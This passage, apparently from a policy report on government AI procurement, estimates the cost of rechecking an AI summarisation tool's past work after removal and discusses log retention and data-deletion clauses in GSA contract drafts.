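Checking the tool's past work may be the larger expense. If it summarised 60,000 reports during the year and an inspector needs ten minutes to recheck each one, the checks would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years of work for one person. This may not clearly count as a cost of removing the system, so the contract should state who pays for it.

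Good records would reduce the work, because inspectors could begin with reports that name the company. GSA's drafts required contractors to preserve logs for at least 90 days after a security incident, but this helps little if the contractor has already deleted the previous year's logs. Both drafts also required contractors to delete government data when a contract ended. An agency that changes supplier should copy the records first, or it could lose the evidence it needs to find the affected reports.
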